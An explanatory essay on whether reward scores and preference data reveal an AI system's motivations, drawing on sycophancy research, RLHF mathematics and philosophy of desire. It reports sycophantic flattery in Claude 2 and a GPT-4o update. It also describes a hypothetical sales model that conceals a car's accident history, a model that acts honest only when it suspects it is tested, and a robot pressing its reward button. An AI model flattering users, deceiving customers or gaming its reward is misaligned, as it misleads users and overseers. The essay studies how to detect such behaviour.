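# Whether reward and preference scores reveal an AI system's motivations

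## Who gives the scores and what is asked of them

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, score the text these models write. During training, the scores determine which answers become more likely. After training, researchers compute other scores from a model's choices or from the activity inside its network, and some describe the results as what the model values or wants. The accuracy of those descriptions matters to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them. A score can be a good indicator of which answers are true or which answers people like while still being a poor indicator of what motivates the system that wrote them.

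*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear. The team tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. A reward model is a separate network that scores answers by predicting which ones human raters would prefer. The team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared the scores for replies that persuasively agreed and replies that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model usually scored the correction higher. Yet two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the stage in which the scores shape the assistant. Claude 2's feedback on a text leaned further towards the user's stated opinion of it, and its analyses of poems more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote them.

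The reward model mostly scored honest answers above flattering ones, yet the policy (the model that produces the outputs being scored) flattered more by the end of training. This leaves open what the scores showed, and whether they showed it about the policy or the reward model.

The details make these results somewhat less paradoxical. On the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 had rated most likely to be true, the flattering reply outscored the explained correction 45% of the time. It outscored a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The tests also used different prompts, and a reward model can give higher scores both to corrections of misconceptions and to warm reviews of bad poems. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. However these results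 are interpreted, the scores rank texts and don't describe Claude 2. In the misconception test, people and other models had written those texts.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model trained to predict text and then trained further on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one, and their choices form the preference data. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then adjust the policy's weights so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

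*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives an example of two replies a rater might compare. A user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. One reply tells the user they are basically right. The other disagrees, explaining that the body may break muscle down but does not turn it into fat.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

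$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the correction scores 2.0 and the agreeing reply 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that raters will choose the correction is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82. Fitting the scores reverses this calculation. If raters chose the correction 82 times in 100, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.82/0.18), or about 1.5. Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the prediction is still 0.82.

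Only the differences between scores carry information. A score of 12 does not mean strong approval, a score of −3 does not mean disapproval, and zero has no special place on the scale. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant added to the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt, and Shapira and colleagues centre the scores within each prompt before using them. The gap between two scores also does not measure how strongly raters felt. If 82 of 100 raters prefer one answer to another, the gap is about 1.5 whether their preferences are firm or slight.

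In the last step the policy trains against the scores, with a brake on how far it can move. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_base the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of π_base, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Adding a constant to every score multiplies all of these results by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels, so the constant has no effect here either.

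That exponential matters for the opening case because it lets a few very high scores outweigh many middling ones. In a variant of an example from Shapira and colleagues' appendix, half of a model's answers to a prompt are honest, and each scores 1. The other half are flattering, and 95% of those score 0 while 5% score 5, for an average of 0.25. An honest answer outscores a flattering one in 19 pairs out of 20. With β at 0.2, the ideal trained policy flatters 47% of the time, slightly less than before training. With β at 1, it flatters 75% of the time. A tester who compared only the average scores of the two kinds of answer would find nothing wrong with the reward model at either setting. Whether anything like this happened with Claude 2 is unknown, since Sharma and colleagues left the interaction between reward model and training algorithm to later work.

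### Four bearers of an evaluation

When someone says an AI system "prefers" honest answers, the preference might belong to the rater, to the reward model, to the policy when a user asks it to judge, or to the policy when it acts.

The meaning of a rater's choice depends on who the rater is and what the instructions were. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compares three public datasets. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users of an open platform, and Community Alignment recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The study used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in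 Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The prompts also differ between the datasets, so the instructions may not explain all of the variation. Still, a preference for agreement found in one of these datasets can't safely be assumed to hold in the others.

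Raters can also be mistaken about what they are rating. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. In the paper's formal account, the true worth of a piece of behaviour is the sum of the strengths of its features, each multiplied by how much the human values that feature. The feedback is the same sum, but calculated with the strengths the human *believes* are present. If a grasp is worth 1 and the evaluator wrongly believes the hand has grasped the ball, the feedback is 1 and the true worth is 0, even though nothing is wrong with the evaluator's values.

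The reward model adds biases of its own because it is built from a language model and retains some of that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The raters can't explain this difference, because the same raters' preferences were used to train both models.

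A grader is whatever scores a policy's outputs. It can be a reward model, a person, a program that runs tests, or another language model with a rubric, and developers often combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on a weighted set of signals that cover, among other things, correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. The updated model noticeably flattered users, and the company began withdrawing it within days. Users in a small trial had liked it, while some expert testers had thought its behaviour slightly off. Because the reward combined several signals, it may not have reflected any single party's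 judgment.

Finally, the policy can be inconsistent with itself. *RankAlign* (2025) studies a mild form of this, the generator-validator gap, in which a model's answer to a question differs depending on whether it is producing an answer or checking one. Such a gap need not involve motives. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) notes that a good checker should approve two correct names for the same illness, while a generator will mostly write the common one, such as "heart attack".

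Wider gaps appear when the policy has to act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap between what a model judges right as an observer and what it does as the agent in the same scenario. In *DelegationBench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user first in 47.5% of cases when it judged a proposed action it was shown, and in 4.2% when it carried out the task itself with tools. The acting version also changed the response format, hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment does not show that the model knew it should ask and went ahead anyway.

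Sycophancy offers a cleaner comparison if the experimenter first confirms that the model knows the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) analyses only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt is neutral. Sharma and colleagues similarly chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, then wrote 300 prompts in which the user credits a poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. With these results, the opening case has an entry for each of the four bearers.

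| Bearer | The task | Result in Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Choose between a correction and a persuasive flattering reply | Mostly the correction, less reliably on harder misconceptions |
| Reward model | Score the same two replies | Correction usually higher; flattering reply higher in 45% of the hardest cases |
| Policy as judge | Name the poet | The right poet |
| Policy as actor | Analyse the poem for a user who names the wrong poet | Frequently the user's error, with no correction |

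Evidence is mixed on whether the reward model's errors caused the policy's sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues scored matched sets of agreeing and correcting replies with public reward models and found that the agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. A model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it came from. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found evidence against this explanation when they ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every major stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

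Yang and colleagues' models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and learned from preference pairs through methods such as direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Their result therefore does not establish what happened to Claude 2. But Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and inferred that earlier training probably contributed, so some of a policy's behavior may not come from the scores.

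### The numbers, and what hangs on them

Arguments about an AI system's motivations use four kinds of number. The training reward is what a training algorithm uses to decide how to change the system's weights. Reward-model scores are a network's predictions of which outputs raters prefer. An inferred reward is one that an observer works out from the system's behaviour, such as the implicit reward calculated from how its output probabilities differ from those of a reference model. A fitted utility is a number that researchers assign to an option so that a statistical model reproduces the system's choices between pairs of options.

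Training rewards and reward-model scores come from outside the policy, while inferred rewards and fitted utilities are at least based on its behaviour. None of these is by definition a motivation, meaning a state that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to a given result.

The distinction matters most when circumstances change. Two policies can earn identical scores by correcting users' mistakes, even if one is motivated to tell the truth and the other to produce whatever its grader rewards. A developer can't tell them apart by their past scores. But if a new grader shares the user's mistake, and both policies can tell what the grader believes, the first will keep correcting the user and the second will start to agree. A developer who has taken the scores as evidence of honesty will expect both to keep correcting the user.

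Claims about AI welfare, meaning whether AI systems can fare well or badly in a way that matters morally, can also go wrong by overlooking who gives the scores and what is asked of them. If a being fares well when it gets what it wants, treating an AI system well requires finding out what it wants. A reward-model score is an odd source of evidence for this because it is a network's prediction of what people would choose. A utility fitted to the system's own choices looks more promising, but a system that picks an option on a questionnaire may act differently when the choice has consequences.

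## Judging something good and being moved to pursue it

If we expect a language model to answer honestly because it rates honesty highly, we assume that judging something good brings some motivation to pursue it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true even of people. Many start from a view named after David Hume, which treats beliefs and desires as distinct states. Its core idea, as Faraci and McPherson (2016) describe it in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, is that a person is motivated to act only if they desire something and believe that acting in that way will achieve it. For example, a woman walks to the shop because she wants milk and believes the shop sells it. If she hears that the shop has closed, she stays at home, though she still wants milk. She also stays at home if she stops wanting milk, though her beliefs about the shop are the same.

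Philosophers say that the two states differ in their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his cart. If butter is on both lists but the cart contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the cart, while the detective should change her list. A desire is like the shopper's list, and a belief is like the detective's.

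A reward model's scores are like a detective's list of what a shopper buys, because developers correct the scores when they don't match raters' choices. The judgment that telling the truth would be *good* is harder to classify as a belief or a desire. It looks like a belief, but people who judge that an action would be good usually show some inclination to do it, and on the Humean view only a desire can supply that inclination.

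### Judgement internalism and the people who seem to refute it

Faraci and McPherson borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Smith. Two people are waiting for a charity collector to knock, and one convinces the other that he ought to give. If he then gives nothing, his companion will look for an explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (2013), imagines a friend who finally agrees, just before the polls close, that he morally ought to vote, but then says he is going to bed because he can't see why that gives him any motive to vote. Most people would find this reply baffling.

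Judgement internalism is the view that explains the bafflement by a necessary connection: anyone who judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. In its simple form internalism allows for weakness of will, since a person can have some motivation to give and a stronger one to keep her money. Combined with the Humean view, it yields an argument about what moral judgements are:

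1. Anyone who judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it.
2. Having a motivation requires a desire, and beliefs alone can't provide one.
3. So a desire, or something that works like one, accompanies every such judgement.
4. The simplest explanation is that the judgement itself is a desire-like state.

The conclusion is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements aren't beliefs. The final step is an inference to the best explanation, so someone who thinks moral judgements are beliefs can resist it by supposing that everyone who makes them also has a standing desire to do what they ought to do. Faraci and McPherson ask why every possible judge would have to have that desire.

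Simple internalism holds that judging something good necessarily brings some motivation to pursue it. One possible person who makes the judgement without the motivation would refute this, however reliably the two go together in daily life. Michael Stocker's proposed counterexample is a listless or deeply depressed person who sincerely judges that he ought to ring a friend, say, but has no motivation to do it. An internalist can answer that the motivation is there but too faint for even the depressed person to notice. That answer is hard to refute, but such a faint motivation wouldn't help predict whether he will make the call.

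Faraci and McPherson also raise the possibility that depression might mask a disposition to act, just as packing a vase safely in a box hides its fragility without removing it. If so, simple internalism would be false even if moral judgements were desire-like states, because the depressed person would have the state without the motivation.

The amoralist is a different case because he has plenty of energy but doesn't care about morality. Plato's Thrasymachus thinks justice is roughly whatever serves the powerful, and he feels no motivation to do what it demands. Bromwich gives more ordinary examples, such as a bully who readily accepts that he shouldn't taunt a classmate but does it anyway. R. M. Hare replied that such people use moral words in inverted commas. A traveller can report that putting elbows on the table is "rude" in some country without caring whether anyone does it. Similarly,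 the amoralist's "wrong" would mean what other people call wrong, and he would have made no moral judgement of his own.

This looks like a convenient way to dismiss counterexamples, and externalists have complained that it doesn't take them seriously. Bromwich defends the internalist side with a case from Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert identifies sofas as reliably as anyone, but he believes that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under any real weight, and that people who talk about sitting on them are deluded. Albert applies the word correctly without understanding the concept. An amoralist who correctly sorts acts into right and wrong might also lack understanding, and internalists hold that a person who doesn't understand "wrong" hasn't judged anything to be wrong.

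If we tested Albert on sofas the way we might test a model on acts, by checking only whether he sorts them correctly, he would pass. Bromwich acknowledges that the two cases differ, because Albert's misunderstanding would come out in conversation, while an amoralist may say standard things about morality.

Other internalists weaken the thesis. One version restricts it to people whose attitudes cohere. This allows for the depressed person, because he also fails to do what he thinks would make him feel better, which looks like a general breakdown between what he thinks and what motivates him. Another version restricts the thesis to normal judges, where "normal" doesn't mean statistically common. The depressed person learned moral concepts and was motivated by them before he lost that motivation. Faraci and McPherson contrast him with someone raised without ethical concepts who joins a society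 that has them. This person learns to follow conversations and to use "ought" as others do, but is never motivated to do what he says he ought to do. It is more tempting to say that he makes moral judgements only in inverted commas, and not real ones.

A language model starts out somewhat like this newcomer. It learns from text how people use "ought", but it is an open question whether later training connects the word with what the model does. A third version of internalism places the connection in the community, holding that no society could have a genuine word for "ought" if its members had never been moved by it. This version allows for one unmoved speaker in an otherwise normal community, so it doesn't help to answer the question about the model.

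Externalists have to explain why judgement and motive go together so often. Faraci and McPherson suggest that several common motives, including kindness, prudence, and the wish to act in ways one can justify to others, each tend to favour what a person thinks she ought to do. They observe that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced they ought to be vegan but aren't motivated, and who seem sincere. The common motives are weak in this case because it is difficult to connect emotionally with the suffering of distant animals. If this explanation is right, the correlation in humans is weak evidence that judgement and motive go together in an AI system, which may have learned the judgements without acquiring the other motives.

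Whether internalism or externalism is true also matters less than it might seem. Suppose a model condemns lying on every questionnaire but has no tendency to avoid it. An externalist would call this a moral judgement without a motive, and Hare would call it a report of what people condemn. Neither would expect the model to tell the truth. And if internalism is true, showing that the model has made a genuine moral judgement requires evidence that it has the motive, which the questionnaire was supposed to provide.

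### A man who turns on radios

Someone could also be moved to do something without judging it good. Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, a man disposed to turn on any radio he comes across. In Pober's (2024) retelling in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Radioman gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. Quinn concluded that a disposition to act isn't enough for desire.

His target was the action-based theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held. In its crudest version, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. That would mean a woman who stutters desires to stutter. In Smith's more careful version, someone desires a result if she is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring it about. This version excludes the stutter, which doesn't come from a belief that some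 action will produce it.

Smith's version requires only that Radioman act on his beliefs about how to get radios playing. He doesn't qualify if he just reaches for the switch of any silent radio and walks on when nothing happens. A Radioman who checks the plug, goes out for batteries, and asks the neighbour to turn hers on does qualify, even though he too sees nothing good in a playing radio.

Several rival theories deny that even the second man desires anything. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case, and Radioman takes no such pleasure. The reward theory of desire, which identifies desires with states of the brain's reward-learning system, also doesn't count a bare disposition as a desire. These theories may well be closer to what people ordinarily mean by wanting. But for predicting which radios will be on by the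 end of the day, the difference between the two Radiomen matters more than whether either has a true desire.

Sycophancy in language models might have a similar structure. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem, even when the assistants could identify the poet correctly. That behaviour doesn't require believing that flattery is good, and it doesn't show whether the assistants would look for other ways to please a user if agreeing stopped working.

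### Desire as a belief about the good

On one view, to desire something is just to believe that it is good, so there is no gap between judging and wanting. Socrates perhaps held this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It has intuitive appeal, since someone who judges it good to go to a parents' meeting seems to need no further motivation to go. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie propose a related view, that to desire something is for it to seem good. A thing can still seem good to someone who believes it isn't, much as one line can still look longer than another after one has measured both and found them equal.

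Animals are a puzzle for both proposals. Rats, for example, seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good.

If desires were beliefs about the good, a reliable reading of what a model believes to be good would also be a reading of what it wants. David Lewis argued in two papers, of 1988 and 1996, that the identity can't hold for a rational agent. His argument takes the thesis in a numerical form. Let $P(A)$ be how confident someone is that $A$ is true, and $V(A)$ how much she wants it to be true. Lewis worked with a decision theory in which $V(A)$ measures how welcome the news of $A$ would be:

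$$V(A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,V(w)$$

The sum runs over the ways $w$ that things might turn out. It weights the value of each by how likely it is if $A$ is true. In the simplest form of the thesis, an outcome has value 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. With $G$ standing for the claim that $A$ would be good, the thesis is that

$$V(A) = P(G)$$

Suppose $A$ is the council planting trees in a woman's street. If she is 60% confident that this would be good, she wants it to degree 0.6. The equation must still hold as she learns more, because it is meant to state what desire is.

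Now suppose she learns that the council is planting the trees. $V(A)$ doesn't change, because it was already an average over only the outcomes in which the trees are planted. Philosophers call this property invariance. Her confidence that planting is good becomes $P(G \mid A)$, her confidence in $G$ given $A$. The thesis has to be true both before and after she learns the news, so $P(G \mid A)$ must equal $P(G)$. This means the news can't give her any evidence about whether planting the trees is good, which is already odd, because a sensible council's decision might be good evidence.

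Worse, the independence breaks down when she learns other things. Suppose she is 50% confident that the council will plant the trees, 60% confident that planting would be good, and treats the two claims as independent. Then someone she trusts tells her that at least one of them is true. She rules out the case where both are false and scales up the probabilities of the other three cases so that they add up to one.

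| Case | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Trees planted, planting good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Trees planted, planting not good | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| No trees, planting would be good | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| No trees, planting would not be good | 0.20 | 0 |

Her confidence that planting would be good has risen to 0.75. But the news ruled out a case without trees, so the chance that planting is good *if it happens* is still 0.375 out of 0.625, or 0.6. $V(A)$ is therefore still 0.6, but the thesis requires it to be 0.75. Only people with extreme opinions avoid the contradiction, such as someone who was certain from the start that the trees would do no good.

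Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, offer a way to save the thesis that they call the indexicality loophole. The word "here" refers to a different place when the speaker moves. If what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, "planting would be good" might similarly express one claim before the news and another afterwards. The 0.75 is then her confidence in the old claim, while the thesis requires only that her desire match her confidence in the new one, which could be 0.6. This reply requires goodness to depend on the mind of the person judging it, and many people who like the idea of desires as beliefs about the good will have hoped for something more objective.

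Other critics question the assumptions of the proof. *Desire Expectation Invariance* challenges invariance and argues that the view that desire follows expected goodness is consistent with Bayesian decision theory. The challenge has some force, because a woman who learns that the trees are already planted may have nothing left to want. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that a defender of the thesis can either adopt a version of causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would cause, or accept the refutation only for hyper-idealised reasoners. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) says that critics have generally accepted the proof and disputed its implications, but argues that one of the proof's essential assumptions is false.

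The dispute has limited consequences for AI systems. Language models are not ideal reasoners, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. It is also only an argument against the claim that desires are identical to beliefs about the good. Such beliefs might still *cause* an agent to pursue what it believes is good. A flaw in the proof would show only that desires might be beliefs about the good. Anyone inferring a model's desires from its beliefs would still have to show that those beliefs affect what it does.

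### What would count as an AI system's desire

The main alternatives to the good-based view are based on behaviour, on the states that produce it, or on both. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), apply several of them to language models and the chatbots built on them. On a dispositional account, to have a belief or desire is to be disposed to act in certain ways in various circumstances. Robert Stalnaker's version defines the two together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief were true.

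Interpretationists, such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, focus on how well beliefs and desires make sense of behaviour as a whole. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this view to language models, saying that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition, and that it doesn't require consciousness or intelligence.

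Dispositionalist and interpretationist accounts of desire usually agree. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character that a language model controlled from an initial description, which included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. To decide whether the character wants the party, a dispositionalist has to check whether its behavioural dispositions as a whole are those of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. An interpretationist can easily explain the character's behaviour by supposing that it wants a party. The accounts are more likely to disagree about a system with a few firm habits but otherwise chaotic behaviour, because it has real local dispositions but no interpretation makes good sense of its behaviour as a whole.

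Representationalists, among them Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, place more requirements on a system's internal workings. They hold that a desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right causal role in what the system does. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this to be the easier approach for language models in the long run. Researchers have less behavioural evidence about a model than about a person, but they can examine everything that happens inside it.

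| Account | What it takes for an AI system to want honesty | A model that rates honesty highly and lies |
|---|---|---|
| Good-based | It believes that honesty is good, or honesty appears good to it | Wants honesty if the rating is sincere, and lies from some stronger desire |
| Dispositional | It would take actions it believes will lead to honesty | Wants honesty only if some of its behaviour bends that way |
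| Interpretationist | A desire for honesty is part of what best explains its behaviour | Has whichever desires make sense of the ratings and lies together |
| Representationalist | An internal state that represents honesty plays a desire's part in producing behaviour | Wants honesty only if such a state affects what it does |

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence suggestive. They describe coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to describe this behavior in terms of what the agent believes about the code and what it wants the program to do. But a user's instructions set the agent's goals, each session may start without memory of the last, and different stages of training may leave competing tendencies with no clear order among them.

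They consider instability the most serious difficulty. A small change in a prompt can change a model's behavior considerably, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. They sketch two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things in different sessions because it doesn't say what it believes. On the second reply, inconsistent answers would be evidence that the model is lying, not that it has no beliefs.

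A model whose goal is to please the person asking would rate honesty highly because that rating would please them. Anyone who relies on ratings to infer the model's motivations could therefore mistake this goal for a motivation to be honest.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a reason why behaviour alone may not settle such questions. When a dog heads for unattended food, an observer can work out what it believes because there is little doubt about what it wants. With a language model, both its beliefs and its drives (if it has any) are uncertain, and different combinations of them can predict the same behaviour. If the model only produces text, an observer also has only its words to go on and can't check them against its deeds, as they could with a person.

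### A working definition and three marks

Smith's version of the action-based theory, applied to AI systems instead of organisms, is the most convenient definition of a motivation for predicting what an AI system will do. It doesn't require pleasure, consciousness or a belief that the result is good. It counts the Radioman who goes out for batteries as motivated, but not the one who only reaches for switches. A system can have several motivations that favour different actions, so it won't necessarily act on any one of them.

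The definition suggests three things to look for.

**Behaviour changes when beliefs about means change.** In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet wants a yellow mango. If she believes there is one in the fridge, she is disposed to go to the fridge. When she learns that her friend took the last one, she should lose interest in the fridge and become more inclined to go to the shop, although she wants the mango just as much. A habit of opening the fridge would persist even after she learned the mango was gone.

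Someone can tend to do what they believe will bring about an outcome without wanting that outcome. Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. If he came to believe that a different serve would cause the double fault, he might start serving that way instead, even though he doesn't want to double-fault.

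Someone who is moved to pursue an outcome will be drawn to different means of achieving it. Janet, who wants a mango, will ask a friend or go to the shop if she believes that either will get her one. The more these means differ, the less likely it is that a separate habit explains each one. The tennis player, by contrast, has no inclination to lose the point by stepping over the line or asking the umpire to award it to his opponent. If he wanted to double-fault, he would find at least some of these alternatives attractive.

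**The pull can outweigh a drawback.** A state that favours an action should be able to outweigh something that counts against it, even if only a little inconvenience. The tennis player would put up with nothing to bring about his double fault, and would gladly put up with something to avoid it. A motive can be real and still fail this test. Janet may have a real craving but be unwilling to go shopping, in which case her staying at home shows only that the craving is weaker than her dislike of the trip. An experimenter should start with small inconveniences and increase them, which also gives some idea of the motive's strength.

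A hypothetical model that sells used cars by chat rates honesty nine out of ten on questionnaires. After reading a file that records a car's accident, it tells a customer that the car has never been in one. Before calling this a lie, a developer would need to confirm that the model had retained and understood the record, since a model that believes its false statement is mistaken and may still be honest.

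The developer could then change what the model believes about the effects of its words. Suppose the model has been describing damaged cars as having "no open issues" and learns that customers take this to mean no accidents. If it has some motivation to leave customers with true beliefs, it should become less inclined to use the phrase. Suppose instead it learns that customers who hear about a repaired accident are more likely to buy. If it starts disclosing accidents only after learning this, its motive is probably to make the sale, even though the disclosures look honest.

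Next, the developer could offer other routes to the same result. The model might be able to attach the car's history to a message, correct the public listing, or tell a manager that a customer has misunderstood. A model that opens every conversation by promising to be upfront but never uses any of these routes has a verbal habit, much like the simpler Radioman's reach for the switch. If the model does use them, the developer can make them harder to use, perhaps by adding one extra step at first and later a delay that risks the sale.

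If the model discloses the accident when this takes one extra step but conceals it when a sale is at risk, it has some motivation to be honest, but another motivation outweighs it. Its high rating was then misleading mainly about how much it would give up for honesty. If honesty never affects what it does, the model resembles the amoralist, and its rating of nine out of ten predicts only what it will write on questionnaires. The example of the listless person is also a reason to check whether the model pursues anything in this setting, including sales. If it doesn't, the test may have masked a motive that would appear elsewhere.

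Even a model that passes on all three counts might be trying to please whoever it thinks is watching. It could correct the listing and accept a delay because it suspects that its honesty is being tested. To check for this, the developer would need a case where the model believes the truth will please nobody: the customer has asked not to hear about accidents, the manager wants the sale, and no one will read the conversation afterwards. If the model still looks for a way to record the accident, a desire to please people is a poor explanation for its behavior.

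## Whether a system trained on a reward comes to want that reward

What a reward does during training doesn't establish what the trained model will want. Suppose developers reward a car-selling model whenever it tells a customer about a car's past accident. They might expect the trained model to want customers to know the truth. A more suspicious observer might expect it to want the reward, and to be honest only as long as honesty is rewarded.

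### What a reward does to a policy

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that let a policy act, score what it did, and adjust its weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The smallest interesting policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and consists of two adjustable numbers called logits, $z_A$ and $z_B$. Its probability of choosing A is

$$\pi(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

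When both logits are 0, this is 0.5. Suppose the policy happens to choose A, and the training program gives that choice a reward of 1. The basic update rule, REINFORCE, changes the logits by

$$\Delta z = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_z \log \pi(A)$$

Here α is the learning rate, R is the reward, and the gradient is the direction to move the logits to make A more likely. For this policy, the gradient is 0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27.

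The reward appears only in the training program, as a multiplier. The policy is two logits, and neither represents a reward. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate (either would raise the probability of A to 0.88), and nobody thinks the policy comes to want a high learning rate.

Many training programs also subtract a baseline, such as the policy's average reward, from each reward. If A always earns 1 and B always earns 0, the average at the start is 0.5. Choosing A then counts as +0.5 and choosing B as −0.5, and either choice raises the probability of A to 0.62. So a reward of zero can lower an action's probability or leave it unchanged, depending on how the developers wrote the program.

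A language model has billions of weights and its actions are pieces of text, but the reward enters the calculation of the weight update in the same place as in a simpler system. Training could still give the model an internal representation of reward, and a developer could write the model's scores into its prompt, but the update doesn't require either.

### Two arguments that reward is not what the policy wants

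Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts by defining a reward optimiser. This is an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A human version would prefer the reward signal that normally comes from eating pizza, without the pizza, to the pizza without the signal. Turner argues that policy-gradient training probably won't produce an agent like this. Put in terms of a robot that earns a reward for throwing away rubbish, the argument runs roughly as follows:

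1. A reward strengthens the processes in the network that produced the rewarded action.
2. When the robot throws something away, those processes are mostly about rubbish, bins and arm movements, and not about reward.
3. So training mostly builds up processes that get rubbish into bins.
4. When the robot later discovers that a button triggers the reward, these same processes determine whether it presses the button.
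5. They favour futures with less rubbish. Pressing the button would train the robot to care about the button instead, so it leaves the button alone.

The first premise is open to doubt because policy gradients don't always reinforce the computations that came before a reward. Turner edited the essay in November 2022 for this reason. In the revised version, he claims only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, so we can infer less from it about what develops inside the network.

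Turner defends the second premise by asking why a robot that works in a blue room would have early thoughts about getting reward any more than about making the wall blue. This is a fair reply if the robot starts with random weights and knows nothing about its training. But the last premise holds only if the robot can already foresee what pressing the button would do to it. A less sophisticated robot might hit the button by accident and then be more likely to hit it again, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of its reach until it can understand the consequences.

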